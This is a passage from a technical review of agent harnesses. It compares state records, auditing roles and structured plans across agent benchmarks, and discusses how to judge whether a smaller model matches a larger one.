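Someone also has to decide what the record contains. Badhe and colleagues write one set of fields for each kind of task. For the 100 hacking puzzles of InterCode CTF, the fields are the flags found so far, the hypotheses tested, the files in use, the current directory and a summary of the commands. Writing these fields isn't much work, but it gives the model a list, in advance, of what is worth remembering.

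### What re-reading the history costs

Suppose that each step adds $c$ tokens to the history and the task takes $T$ steps. Both designs send the fixed instructions every time, so we can leave those out. With a full history, the model reads $c$ tokens at the first step, $2c$ at the second and so on, which adds up to

$$c + 2c + \dots + Tc = \frac{cT(T+1)}{2} \approx \frac{cT^2}{2}$$

If the record and the latest observation together take $b$ tokens, the model reads $bT$ tokens in total. With 100 steps, 1,000 new tokens a step and $b$ = 4,000, it reads about 5.05 million tokens with the full history and 0.4 million with the record. Doubling the task to 200 steps roughly quadruples the full-history total, to 20.1 million, but only doubles the total with the record, to 0.8 million.

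The saving is much smaller on short tasks. With the same numbers, the two designs use the same number of tokens over seven steps, and the twelve calls of the Lisbon job would take 78,000 tokens with the history and 48,000 with the record.

The saving in money is also smaller than the saving in tokens. Model providers often charge less for the part of a prompt that repeats the previous prompt word for word, and almost all of a growing history is repeated at each step. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the 5.05 million tokens would cost as much as 595,000 new ones. That is only about one and a half times the cost of the record, which may not qualify for the discount because it changes at every step.

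Badhe and colleagues found that total tokens in the warehouse task grew about as the formulas predict. Going from 10 to 100 steps multiplied the total by 132 with a full history and by 11 with SKILL.state. At 100 steps, the full history used 1.25 million tokens and SKILL.state used 65,000. But the second formula assumes that the record stays small. That is reasonable for a warehouse with a fixed number of shelves, but not for a list of tested hypotheses, which gets longer as the agent works.

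### A record beside the history, or instead of it

One baseline in the same study gives the model both a structured record and the full history, so the effect of adding a record can be separated from that of deleting the history. The warehouse and repository tasks below had 100 steps, and their scores are the share of correct actions. The other scores are the share of tasks completed.

| Task and model | History only | Record and history | Record only |
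|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 91% | 94% |
| Warehouse, Gemma 4 31B | 21% | 42% | 42% |
| Warehouse, Qwen3-8B | 15% | 31% | 34% |
| Software repository, Gemini 3 Flash | 53% | 63% | 78% |
| Hacking puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash | 43.2% | 41.8% | 54.2% |
| Retail customer service, Gemini 3 Flash | 48.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| Airline customer service, Gemini 3 Flash | 21.8% | 28.1% | 32.4% |

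In the warehouse, most of the gain came from adding the record. In the hacking puzzles, adding a record to the history didn't help, and the whole gain came with removing the history. Badhe and colleagues attribute that gain to the explicit list of hypotheses, which stops the model from repeating failed commands. But the setup in the middle column also includes a record, so the list can't be the full explanation.

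The comparison is imperfect because the prompts differ in other ways. The model with both is told to update its state "if necessary", while SKILL.state requires a change in a fixed format at every step. Some of the difference between the last two columns may come from models that didn't keep their state up to date.

Deleting the history didn't always help either. In 25-step repository tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 94% with both and 88% with the record alone.

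### Separating the work from the audit

In SKILL.state, the model that does the work also decides what goes into the record. LongHorizon-Harness, from Ma and colleagues, divides the job among three roles, normally all played by the same model.

A manager keeps the task state but can't see or operate the computer. It picks one subtask and writes a short contract that sets a goal, criteria for success and limits on what may change. An executor starts with a fresh context, does the subtask and writes a report. An auditor then inspects the result with read-only tools. It sees the executor's report but not its reasoning or its log of actions. The manager marks a requirement as completed only if the audit supports it. The harness then discards the executor's history and the next round begins.

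This would help with the held seat in the Lisbon job. If the executor reported that it had bought Carla's ticket, the auditor would look up the booking and find that the airline was only holding the seat until payment. The manager would leave the purchase on the list, and Carla's old ticket would stay valid.

Ma and colleagues compared their harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Qwen 3.7-Plus as the model in both. On WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks mix desktop programs with the command line, their harness had a pass rate of 80.7%, compared with 51.8% for Claude Code, but used 2.3 times as many tokens. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, their harness had a success rate of 77.2%, compared with 69.7% for Claude Code, and used 24% fewer tokens.

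A task in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, shows one way the harness helps. When a dialog box stopped responding, the plain agent noticed but kept trying it for more than 400 steps. LongHorizon-Harness recorded the failed attempt and the missing evidence, so later executors went directly to the evidence. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92 with the harness.

The results on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks, are harder to interpret because the baseline could only use the graphical interface, while LongHorizon-Harness could also run commands. Qwen's completion rate rose from 2.8% to 8.3% with the harness. In a test of Claude Opus 4.7 on 34 of the tasks, with the same difference in tools, the number completed rose from 7 to 12. The harness completed eight tasks that the plain agent had not, but failed three that it had.

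### A project record for programmers

Coding agents have a different problem with state, because changing a function in one file can break code, tests or documentation somewhere else. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StateHarness*, keep the agent's history and add four files that the agent updates as it works:

- the current problem and the agent's best guess about it, in at most 200 characters
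- a log of findings, edits, test results and decisions
- notes on which other files a change might affect
- a list of procedures that have failed, with advice on whether to use them again

The harness uses fixed rules to copy the most relevant parts into a short brief for the model. Before the agent changes a function's interface or deletes a file, the harness also searches the project for code, tests and documents that may depend on it. If the agent keeps reopening the same file or shows other signs of being stuck, a separate model session reads the full log and looks for something the agent has overlooked.

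All the tests used Claude Sonnet 5. On RefactorBench, where the agent restructures existing code, StateHarness raised the share of fully completed task chains from 29.4% to 35.3%. Those percentages equal 5/17 and 6/17, so the difference may be a single chain. More detailed checks give better evidence. The requested changes were correct 94.6% of the time without StateHarness and 95.9% with it, while the pass rate on checks of the follow-up work rose from 87.0% to 95.4%. That second gain came from imports and documentation, and calls to the changed functions didn't improve. On five long command-line tasks, the average reward rose from 0.427 to 0.576.

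Zou and colleagues also ran LongHorizon-Harness. On ChainSWE, where an agent fixes a series of related bugs in one project, it did worse than plain Claude Code:

| | Claude Code | StateHarness | LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Working tests broken | 16 | 23 | 47 |
| Leftover inconsistencies | 60 | 43 | 69 |
| Recorded tokens | 24,900 | 35,300 | 208,000 |
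| Time | 300 s | 383 s | 2,214 s |

StateHarness fixed more bugs, but it also broke more tests that had passed before. Zou and colleagues don't establish why. Perhaps an agent that works through more bugs edits more code and has more chances to break something. Keeping a record of what the project depends on did not stop the agent from breaking these tests. The token counts leave out part of the extra diagnostic sessions, so StateHarness uses somewhat more tokens than the table shows.

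LongHorizon-Harness beat plain Claude Code on the five command-line tasks, with an average reward of 0.525. Its poor result on ChainSWE may be specific to that benchmark, but it shows that an audited record and eight times as many tokens don't guarantee an improvement.

### Training a model to manage its own context

In all these systems, people decide when and how the agent keeps its record. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) leaves that to the model. Its StateLM models can search a long document, read part of it, write a note and delete earlier messages from their own prompt. Typically, a model reads a passage, saves the useful facts in a note outside the prompt, and then deletes the passage.

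The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on demonstrations by Claude Opus 4.1, which used the method to answer questions about novels and stories. They kept the runs in which Claude reached the right answer and deleted text promptly, which gave about 36,000 training examples. They then trained the two larger models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong or unfinished ones.

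Before the reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter StateLM answered 83.8% of questions about novels correctly, compared with 65.9% for ordinary Qwen3-8B. On questions about long chat histories, it scored 58.9% against 45.4%. It did this with a context window of 32,000 tokens, a quarter the size of the ordinary model's. On BrowseComp-Plus, a research test in which both models could search and had the larger window, StateLM scored 46.2% and Qwen3-8B scored 5.6%.

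Small models used the tools poorly without special training. When Liu and colleagues gave the same tools and detailed instructions to untrained Qwen3 models, even the 14-billion-parameter one completed and correctly answered at most 30% of the questions about long documents. The models often failed to delete text before their context overflowed. The much larger Qwen3-235B could use the tools without special training and scored 80.7% on the novels.

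These results show that small models can learn to manage their context. They are weaker evidence that they can track a task that changes, because a novel stays the same while the model reads it. Besides note-taking, the training taught StateLM to search and reread over about 20 rounds, following examples from a stronger model, whereas the ordinary model answered the document and chat questions after a single reading.

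### What produced the gains

A harness with a state record may do better because of the record itself, more frequent checks, more computation or shorter prompts. LongHorizon-Harness changes all of these at once, and Ma and colleagues don't test it with individual parts removed. Zou and colleagues don't do this for StateHarness either. On WeaveBench, LongHorizon-Harness's auditor used 19% of the tokens and its manager used 3%, so the jump to 80.7% could come mostly from the auditor's checks. Giving the plain agent the same auditor and the same number of tokens, but no separate record, would test this.

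Other studies rule out some of the explanations, at least for their own systems. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Ledger, a system that leaves the history in place and makes no extra model calls. Ordinary code records which parts of each file the agent has read, what it has changed and which commands it has run. If the agent edits a file after reading it, Ledger marks the earlier reading as possibly out of date. It shows the model a summary of these records at the end of the prompt, so the discount for repeated text still applies. Ledger also checks each new command. If the agent asks to reread something unchanged, Ledger refers it to the earlier result, and if the agent reruns a test without having edited anything, Ledger adds a warning.

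On the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, Ledger raised the share of bugs solved from 56.2% to 64.2% for GPT-5 mini and from 75.8% to 81.0% for MiniMax M2.5, while total costs fell by about 30%. A shorter history or extra model calls can't explain these gains. Most of the increase in solved bugs came from a program that checked commands against the record and stepped in when the agent was about to repeat something it had done, while showing the record to the model mainly saved money.

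MAGE, the memory system from Chen and colleagues, is useful here because they removed its parts one at a time. MAGE summarizes each finished subtask, has a model check the summary against the task, and returns to an earlier point if it finds a mistake. These are the success rates and average tokens per task for Qwen3.6-27B on shopping and travel tasks whose later choices depend on earlier ones:

| | Shopping | Tokens | Travel | Tokens |
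|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no MAGE | 33.3% | 1.5M | 5.2% | 3.2M |
| MAGE | 39.3% | 1.0M | 15.2% | 2.0M |
| MAGE without summaries | 32.0% | 2.5M | 8.5% | 3.5M |
| MAGE without checks | 32.7% | 0.9M | 10.0% | 1.3M |
| MAGE without going back | 35.3% | 1.2M | 10.0% | 2.6M |

On shopping, removing either the summaries or the checks eliminated the six-point gain over the full history, so we can't divide that gain between them. An unchecked record was still cheaper than the full history, and in travel planning it also performed better. Other memory systems in the same study, which look up notes by topic, scored 11% to 20% on shopping, well below the full history.

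The example from Zou and colleagues involving sqlglot, a program that translates between database languages, raises the same difficulty in a single run. Plain Claude Code fixed a bug, ran the tests for that bug and stopped, although it had broken ten other tests. With StateHarness, the agent ran more tests, found that it had broken one and narrowed its fix. StateHarness kept the earlier test results, but it also gave the agent an instruction to rerun tests for the files it changed, and a plain agent with only that instruction might have done as well.

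Two controlled comparisons give better evidence that the content of a record matters. *Agent Harness Awareness* (2026) tested models with verified information about the host system, with neutral text in the same format, and with neither. Models completed a single tool dispatch in 69 of 72 cases with the verified information, 50 with the neutral text and 47 with neither, so the format itself made little difference. However, each case tested a single decision rather than a long task.

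In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), an agent worked on 93 tasks that each involved several desktop programs. Turning off its state signals lowered its score by 6.1 points when the prompt held only the latest screenshot and by 5.1 points when it held every screenshot, so the signals seem to help whether the visual history is short or long. But they included reminders to save files and a rule that blocked repeated failures, so this experiment, too, is partly a test of intervention. The researchers also ran each condition only once.

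### An accurate table can still fail to help

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests how agents perform when they have the correct state but don't reason about it. The agent has to move files without breaking locks that change during the task. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B broke fewer locks when they wrote out reasoning before each action. Giving them an accurate table of the state instead did not produce the same benefit.

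This counts against the bottleneck claim. If these agents failed only because they had lost track of the locks, the table should have fixed the problem. Apparently they also needed to work out what the table meant for the next command. The finding covers only small models and one kind of task. It doesn't conflict with SKILL.state, which lets the model reason at every step and deletes the reasoning afterwards. But it suggests that a harness that stores the state shouldn't cut the reasoning to save money.

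### When the record is wrong

An agent that sees only the record can't recover from a bad note by checking what happened, as an agent with a full history sometimes can. Badhe and colleagues examined the errors that Gemma 4 31B made in the 100-step warehouse, where it scored 42%. In 68% of the errors, the model had overwritten or deleted entries it should have kept. Another 20% involved the wrong type of data, and 12% were formatting errors.

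The harness can reject a badly formatted change, but a change that erases the wrong shelf may look valid. For example, if the record kept all 500 shelves under one heading, a model that replaced the contents with only the shelf it had just used would lose the other 499. Badhe and colleagues conclude that smaller models fail at producing structured output more than at reasoning. That may be right, but choosing what to keep in the record also takes some understanding of what the task will need.

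Outdated entries also cause errors. In *Computation, Not Memory*, notes from earlier steps helped agents that weren't reasoning, until a later event made a note wrong. Those agents then barely responded to the event, whereas agents that reasoned afresh adjusted their actions. A replaceable record can work better than a growing history in this situation if the agent is told about the change. When an alert reported that someone else had moved an item in the warehouse, SKILL.state corrected its record at once, while agents with a history kept acting on the old location for five to eight steps. None of the systems handled a cancelled order correctly.

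An independent auditor catches only some wrong entries. Ma and colleagues report that the auditor sometimes confirmed the old state after a user had supplied new information. In tasks with hidden scoring rules, the harness sometimes misinterpreted the goal and then verified the wrong answer with confidence. On Terminal-Bench's data-science tasks, success fell from 79% to 67%. Checking was also the weak point of *StructAgent* (2026), whose most common failures included accepting weak evidence and missing that a later action had undone earlier progress.

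A correct entry doesn't help if the agent ignores it. In one StateHarness run, the agent recorded that its compression program had missed its targets and needed more tuning, but then stopped without tuning it further.

### What an agent loses with its history

The argument for deleting the history holds only if everything useful is already in the record. Badhe and colleagues describe three situations where it isn't. The designers may not know in advance what the record should contain. A fact may turn out to matter only later, as with Ben's need for wheelchair assistance. Or the task may be about the history itself, as when the agent has to explain to the user why Carla's seat cost so much.

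Keeping a model's earlier reasoning in the prompt can also help. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that doing so consistently improved results on agent benchmarks, especially in research and software tasks. *DeepTool* (2026) found gains on all seven of its benchmarks, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found gains of about 2–5% on conversations with several rounds of tool calls. Rakhsha and colleagues' larger models also did worse without their history, even when they had an accurate summary of the state.

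Deleting old reasoning may have helped thinking models in the running-total experiments, but there the last reply contained everything the models needed. In a long search, the reasons for ruling out an idea may appear only in the old reasoning, so deleting it would lose them.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested this more directly. Their method keeps every action and observation but deletes most of the earlier reasoning, starting with the passages that a small model finds most predictable. On 260 office, coding, security and web tasks, the average reward rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, and input tokens fell by a quarter.

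When a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, agents later had to rederive it, reason further or make a new plan 67% of the time. Once the conclusion was in a file, code or a tool's output, this fell to 36%. In controlled reruns, deleting the latest reasoning lowered the score, but deleting the reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code did not change the final score. When a tool's reply was hidden after the agent had seen it, the agent made another call to get it back.

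That last remedy works for information the agent can look up again. The agent could search again for Carla's fares, but it couldn't recover its reason for rejecting one of them if it hadn't recorded that reason. A harness can reduce this risk by keeping the full log on disk and only a short brief in the prompt, as StateHarness does with its log of findings. However, the agent will check the log only if it realizes that something is missing from the brief.

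## What a structured plan adds to a given model

A plan can help an agent notice what is missing from its record, because the plan lists the steps that should happen as well as those that already have. How much this helps a given model depends on what the plan contains and how much of it the harness enforces.

### Forms of plan

The loosest form is a written plan. The model writes a list of steps, or a person supplies one, and the harness puts it in the prompt but doesn't force the model to follow it.

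A dependency graph divides the task into subtasks and shows which ones need the results of others. The harness can use the graph to hold back a subtask until everything it depends on has finished, run independent subtasks at the same time, and give each subtask only the results it needs.

A tree of alternatives gives the plan several ways to reach a goal. "Get Carla to Lisbon by Wednesday night" might branch into a direct flight, a connection through Madrid, and a flight to Porto followed by a train. If the direct flight sells out, the harness marks that branch as failed and tries the next. If every branch fails, it prompts the model to repair the plan, perhaps by adding a search for Tuesday flights.

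### The Lisbon job as a graph

The whole rebooking job makes a small dependency graph, in which each arrow means "must finish before":

```
look up Ana   → search Ana   ┐                  ┌ buy Ana   → cancel Ana's old ticket
look up Ben   → search Ben   ├→ choose 3 seats →┤ buy Ben   → cancel Ben's old ticket
look up Carla → search Carla ┘  (at most $900)  └ buy Carla → cancel Carla's old ticket
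```

The harness can use the graph to make most decisions about order. Twelve calls can go in about 479 million orders, but only 8,100 are consistent with this graph. If seats and prices stay the same, all 8,100 work equally well, so the harness can pick one without input from the model.

With a structured plan, the model also needs less information from earlier steps. The step that cancels Ben's old ticket needs only the ticket number and the receipt for his new seat, so the harness can leave the lists of flights out of that prompt. The model doesn't need a running total either, because it chooses all three seats at once with every fare in the prompt. But if Carla's seat sells out after the agent has bought the other two, the agent has to choose again, and it then needs the remaining budget of $420. The graph won't contain that figure unless someone has added a field for money spent.

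The graph doesn't catch wrong inferences, such as the impossible Madrid connection or the held seat recorded as bought.

### A plan with ticks is a state record

Suppose the harness marks each step complete as it finishes. After call eight, the graph shows three completed lookups, three completed searches and two completed purchases, with one purchase and three cancellations remaining. This is the whole task state except for the money. If an agent with this graph does better than one without it, the reason could be better planning or better state tracking.

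To separate the effect of planning from that of tracking progress, it would help to compare four versions of the agent: one with no plan, one with a plan but no steps ticked off, one with only a list of completed steps, and one with a plan whose steps are ticked off as they are completed. If the list of completed steps worked as well as the ticked plan, the benefit would come from tracking progress. None of the experiments described below includes all four versions.

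In *Atomic Task Graph* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model splits a task into smaller parts until each is a single tool call. The harness then runs the resulting graph and records each call's input, output, status and any errors. With Mistral-7B on the household chores of ALFWorld, the success rate was 55.7%, compared with 6.6% for a plain step-by-step agent. However, a missing comparison leaves much of this difference unexplained.

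Zhang and colleagues then removed two parts of the system, one at a time. Removing the check of the plan before execution lowered the success rate by 4.9 points, and removing repair lowered it by 7.7. Together, these losses equal about a quarter of the 49-point gain. The rest could come from how the model split the task, the recorded results or the shorter prompts.

### Plans that nobody updates

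An experiment in which the plan never changes avoids part of this problem. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns the steps of worked solutions to maths problems into small tools, such as one that lists the common divisors of two numbers. The model sees each tool's description but not its code, and must feed the result of one tool into the next. The researchers count only dependent steps, so two calculations that could run side by side count as one.

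On 329 hard questions, they compared a plain agent with one that first wrote a brief plan. Both received only the tools intended for each question. The arrows in the table run from the plain agent's accuracy to the planning agent's:

| Dependent steps | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% → 40% | 0% → 60% | 40% → 20% |
| 3 | 45% → 60% | 30% → 23% | 37% → 35% |
| 4 | 48% → 62% | 42% → 42% | 29% → 23% |
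| 5 | 48% → 54% | 30% → 22% | 37% → 34% |
| 6 | 51% → 59% | 37% → 34% | 25% → 29% |
| 7 | 68% → 77% | 41% → 55% | 45% → 59% |
| 8 or more | 46% → 69% | 46% → 23% | 0% → 23% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that planning preserves accuracy more consistently as the number of dependent steps grows. This matches the results for GPT-4o mini, which planning hurt slightly on shorter chains and helped on longer ones. Planning helped Qwen at every length, but the gain did not grow steadily, and planning halved Llama's accuracy on the longest chains. Judging by the percentages, only five questions had two steps and only 13 had eight or more, so a 23-point difference in the bottom row is probably three questions.

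The harness never marked any steps as done, so better records of progress can't explain Qwen's gain, although a model may find its place more easily by comparing its past calls with a written plan. The comparison covers only older models. GPT-5 scored 99% on the main set of questions while calling a tool on just 4% of them, so we would learn little from those questions about how planning affects its tool use.

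### Do agents follow their own plans?

A written plan can guide an agent only if the agent follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then work in an ordinary agent loop with those plans in the prompt. For each run, a program checked whether the agent carried out all the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

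The models kept to their plans in only 12% to 45% of runs on household chores, website tasks from Mind2Web and software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. On WebArena, another set of website tasks, they kept to them in 42% to 68% of runs.

Qwen3.6-35B kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, it kept to 31.5% of plans with four or five steps, 17.9% of those with six or seven, and 8.6% of those with eight to ten. These rates are close to what the horizon formula gives if the model follows each step about 77% of the time, whatever the plan's length. On the household chores, its rate fell faster, from 36.5% to 9.5% and then 1.2%.

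These figures are rough. Two people judged whether the agent had kept to its plan in 100 of the runs and agreed only 71% of the time. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Departing from a plan can also be sensible. An agent that planned to finish rebooking Ana before starting on Ben would break its plan by searching for all three flights first, but it would be more likely to stay within the budget.

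The researchers also built harnesses that enforced four kinds of plan. One followed a fixed list. Another revised the remaining steps as results came in. In the third, a coordinator divided the task into subgoals and handed them to workers. The last tried up to four plans, each from a fresh start, and used an AI judge to pick the best run. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| | Household chores | Mind2Web | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
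|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 5.8% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Written plan, not enforced | 48.0% | 3.8% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Fixed list | 55.6% | 4.8% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Revised along the way | 63.3% | 5.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Subgoals | 84.0% | 4.1% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Several plans tried | 91.8% | 5.7% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

The written plan made little difference to any of the three models, changing their success rates by between −2.4 and +4.4 points across the four benchmarks. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, human-written plans added 23 to 30 points even though agents were free to ignore them, but those plans included company rules and directions for finding facts. A plan that a model writes for itself before starting contains only what the model already knows or can work out.

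Enforced subgoals helped much more on the household chores, raising DeepSeek's success rate by 36 points over the written plan. Oota and colleagues attribute such gains to carrying out the plan in the form the model chose. They may be right, but a harness that assigns subgoals also has to track which ones are finished, and each worker has a narrower job. Better tracking could therefore account for some of the 36 points.

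Trying several plans gives the agent extra chances, which explains part of its success. To allow for this, the researchers gave the plain agent three attempts and the same judge. It still scored 12 to 38 points lower than the planning version on the household chores and 15 to 23 points lower on WebArena. However, the method requires the agent to be able to start again, so it doesn't suit tasks with actions that can't be undone, such as buying tickets.

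A plan's rated quality was a weak predictor of whether it would work. On the household chores, an AI judge gave DeepSeek's written plans an average of 2.84 out of 3, and the agent succeeded 48% of the time. When the agent tried several plans, the ones it used scored only 2.53. Within each method, the correlation between a plan's score and success was at most 0.19. This fits Sun and colleagues' earlier finding that better plans brought only small gains on customer-service tasks.

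### Repairing a plan when a step fails

*STRUCTUREDAGENT* (Lobo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles web tasks with a tree of alternatives that the harness manages. A typical task is to find three wireless printers under $150 that support AirPrint and borderless photo printing. Some parts of the tree succeed only if everything below them succeeds, while others need only one option to succeed. The harness records the status of each part and calls the model for smaller jobs, such as splitting a task, ranking options or checking whether a part is finished.

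If a required step fails, the harness drops the steps planned after it and prompts the model to repair that part of the tree. Once the model has used up its allowed repairs, the harness marks the part as failed and moves up to the larger part that contains it.

With Claude 3.7 on shopping tasks, this agent succeeded 46.7% of the time, averaged over three AI judges. AgentOccam, which also plans with a tree but leaves the model to manage it, scored 38.9%. A plain agent that could see all its past actions scored 23.3%. The 8-point lead over AgentOccam therefore comes from managing the tree differently. The 23-point lead over the plain agent is closer to a measure of how much planning with a tree helps.

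The smaller lead is less certain. When one person graded 60 hard shopping tasks, the new agent passed 56.7% and AgentOccam 55.0%, a difference of one task. The grader may have been too lenient. In the printer task, AgentOccam passed although it had not confirmed all the features it claimed, while the new agent failed after reporting that none of its printers fully met the requirements. Tests scored by code support a modest lead. With Claude 3.5, the new agent completed 53% of 630 WebArena tasks and AgentOccam 46%.

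Kimi K2 showed no overall gain, with the two agents scoring 40.1% and 39.9% on 281 WebArena tasks. Lobo and colleagues think K2 is worse at splitting tasks and ranking options. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, since the harness can only work with the tree the model produces. K2 has about a trillion parameters, so the problem isn't simply that the model is small.

The researchers also switched off repair and alternatives separately, using Claude Haiku 4.5. These are the results on the hard shopping tasks, scored by two AI judges:

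| Features switched on | Success, Gemini as judge | Success, Opus as judge | Browser actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and alternatives | 38.3% | 14.5% | 43 |
| Repair only | 35.0% | 20.0% | 46 |
| Alternatives only | 13.3% | 8.5% | 11 |
| Neither | 16.7% | 6.8% | 12 |

Repair raised the success rate according to both judges, and at least doubled it in three of the four comparisons. Alternatives brought no reliable gain, but the trees contained fewer than one choice per task on average, so the experiment barely tested them. Agents that could repair their plans also took about four times as many actions (last column), which could also explain the benefit of repair. A plain agent told to keep going for 40 actions might achieve some of the same gain, although in PlanBench-XL telling agents to continue raised most models' scores by less than five points.

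### Growing a plan from what the agent finds

Research is hard to plan in advance because one answer can change what to look for next. *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) compared three ways of planning it, all with Qwen3-32B. The first drew up the whole dependency graph of subtasks at the start and never changed it. The second also started with a whole graph but patched it as results came in. The third started with an empty graph and added a few subtasks at a time.

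In the third version, each finished subtask returns an answer, a confidence level and a list of doubts. A coordinator marks the result as successful, uncertain or not found, and then decides what to add. It can order up to two further attempts at a subtask that didn't succeed. These are the shares of questions each version answered correctly, with a plain agent for comparison:

| | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
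|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, long context window | 31.3% | 39.8% | 58.0% |
| One fixed plan | 33.3% | 42.7% | 55.0% |
| Advance plan with patches | 42.0% | 50.5% | 61.0% |
| Plan grown from evidence | 47.3% | 55.3% | 65.0% |

The fixed plan did about as well as the plain agent, so on these questions the graph was useful mainly when it could change. Growing the graph produced 17 more correct answers out of 353 than patching it. Each version was run only once, but the advantage appeared on all three benchmarks. Extra computation can't explain it, since patching used 18% to 40% more tokens, partly because more of its subtasks contributed nothing to the final answer.

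The study also tested what each subtask should see. Normally, a subtask receives only short summaries from the subtasks it directly depends on. Without this rule, average accuracy fell by 10.4 points from 55.9%. Replacing the growing plan with a patched one lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and replacing it with a fixed plan lowered it by 12.2. The choice of what to pass on therefore mattered about as much as the way of planning. Growing the plan also depends on the coordinator's marks, which are a state record, so even the gain over a patched plan doesn't come from planning alone.

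An agent rebooking flights would probably gain less from extending its plan as it works, because the main steps are known before it starts. It should still search for fares before fixing Carla's flight in the plan.

### When a plan gets in the way

Enforcing a plan can make an agent worse. On WebArena, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 45.5% without a plan to 37.2% with a fixed list of steps, and Gemma's fell from 31.8% to 29.0%. Qwen's rose by about three points. The losses probably occurred because the models wrote their lists before seeing how the website worked, and the harness then made them follow those guesses. DeepSeek barely improved when it could revise the remaining steps along the way.

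Advising a model to plan can also worsen its performance when nothing enforces the advice. All three models did slightly worse on Mind2Web with a written plan, and all four models tested on AgentFloor, another agent benchmark, did worse with a plan-first prompt.

The quality of the plan matters even if the agent is free to ignore it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models and eight variations of the plan it was told to follow. The standard plan helped agents fix more bugs, but they did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. When periodically reminded of the plan, agents followed it more closely and succeeded more often. Since a reminder doesn't improve the plan, this suggests some agents had lost track of instructions they already had, which supports the bottleneck claim.

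A plan may make no difference on short tasks. On a set of simpler web tasks, Lobo and colleagues' agent and AgentOccam both succeeded about 80% of the time, within 1.5 points of each other. Oota and colleagues found that enforced plans had a small advantage on short tasks, which grew as tasks got longer.

Oota and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models can tell which kind of plan a task needs. The models' choices worked no better than the same mix of choices assigned to tasks at random. For now, the person who designs the harness has to decide what to enforce. A rule such as "buy the new ticket before cancelling the old one" is a good candidate for enforcement because it holds whichever flights the search turns up. The plan should leave the choice of flight open until the agent has seen the fares.

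## When a smaller model counts as matching a larger one

In EnterpriseOps-Gym, Qwen3-4B with human-written plans beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 without plans but lost to Sonnet with the same plans. Whether the smaller model counts as matching the larger one therefore depends on whether the larger model also gets the plans.

### Three meanings of "match"

| Meaning | What the comparison requires |
|---|---|
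| Substitution | The small model with structure does as well as the large model without it |
| Levelling | The small model does as well as the large one when both have the structure |
| Equal value | The small model finishes as many jobs for the same total cost |

Substitution is the easiest to show, because only the smaller model gets help. It matters most to a company that can't use the large model, perhaps because its data has to stay on its own computers. A company that can use either model and has already built the harness will want to know about levelling, since it can put the large model in the same harness.

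Levelling requires the small model to gain more from the structure than the large one does:

$$\text{gap with structure} = \text{gap without} + \text{large model's gain} - \text{small model's gain}$$

For Sonnet and Qwen3-4B, this comes to 13.1 + 29.9 − 26.8 = 16.2 points, so the human plans did not close the gap between the two models.

Equal value depends on prices and on what failures cost. Suppose an attempt costs $c$, succeeds with probability $p$, and costs a further $F$ to detect and undo if it fails. If the agent can keep trying and every attempt has the same chance, the average cost of a finished job is

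$$\frac{c + (1-p)F}{p}$$

A cheap model can be expensive by this measure if it fails often and its failures do damage. In the Lisbon job, $F$ might include the price of a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day. The harness also adds to $c$ if it makes extra model calls, and the expert who writes the plans costs money too.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Researchers often say that two models perform equally well because a statistical test found no significant difference between them. Such a test only checks whether the data rule out a difference of exactly zero. A small study can rule out very little, so it often finds no significant difference even when the true difference is large.

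Suppose two models each attempt 45 separate jobs and both succeed on 27. The observed difference is zero, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about −17 to +17 percentage points, so the larger model could still be 15 points better.

An equivalence test makes the researcher show that the difference is small. The researcher first picks a margin, such as ten points, that is small enough not to matter in practice. Two one-sided tests then ask whether the data rule out the small model being worse by more than the margin, and whether they rule out its being better by more than the margin. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, the models pass when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. For two models tried on separate sets of $n$ jobs, the interval extends on each side of the observed difference by roughly

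$$1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{p_S(1-p_S) + p_L(1-p_L)}{n}}$$

where $p_S$ and $p_L$ are the success rates of the small and large models. If both rates are 60%, showing equivalence within ten points takes about 130 jobs per model, and within five points about 520. Giving both models the same jobs usually lowers these numbers, because some jobs are hard for everyone.

A buyer may not care whether the smaller, cheaper model is better than the larger one. Researchers can then use a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the smaller model is worse by more than the margin.

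Whether a smaller model counts as matching a larger one depends on the margin of difference allowed. With a margin of ten percentage points, a smaller model that succeeds 52% of the time can count as equivalent to a larger one that succeeds 60%, if the study is large enough.

### Equal scores without any added structure

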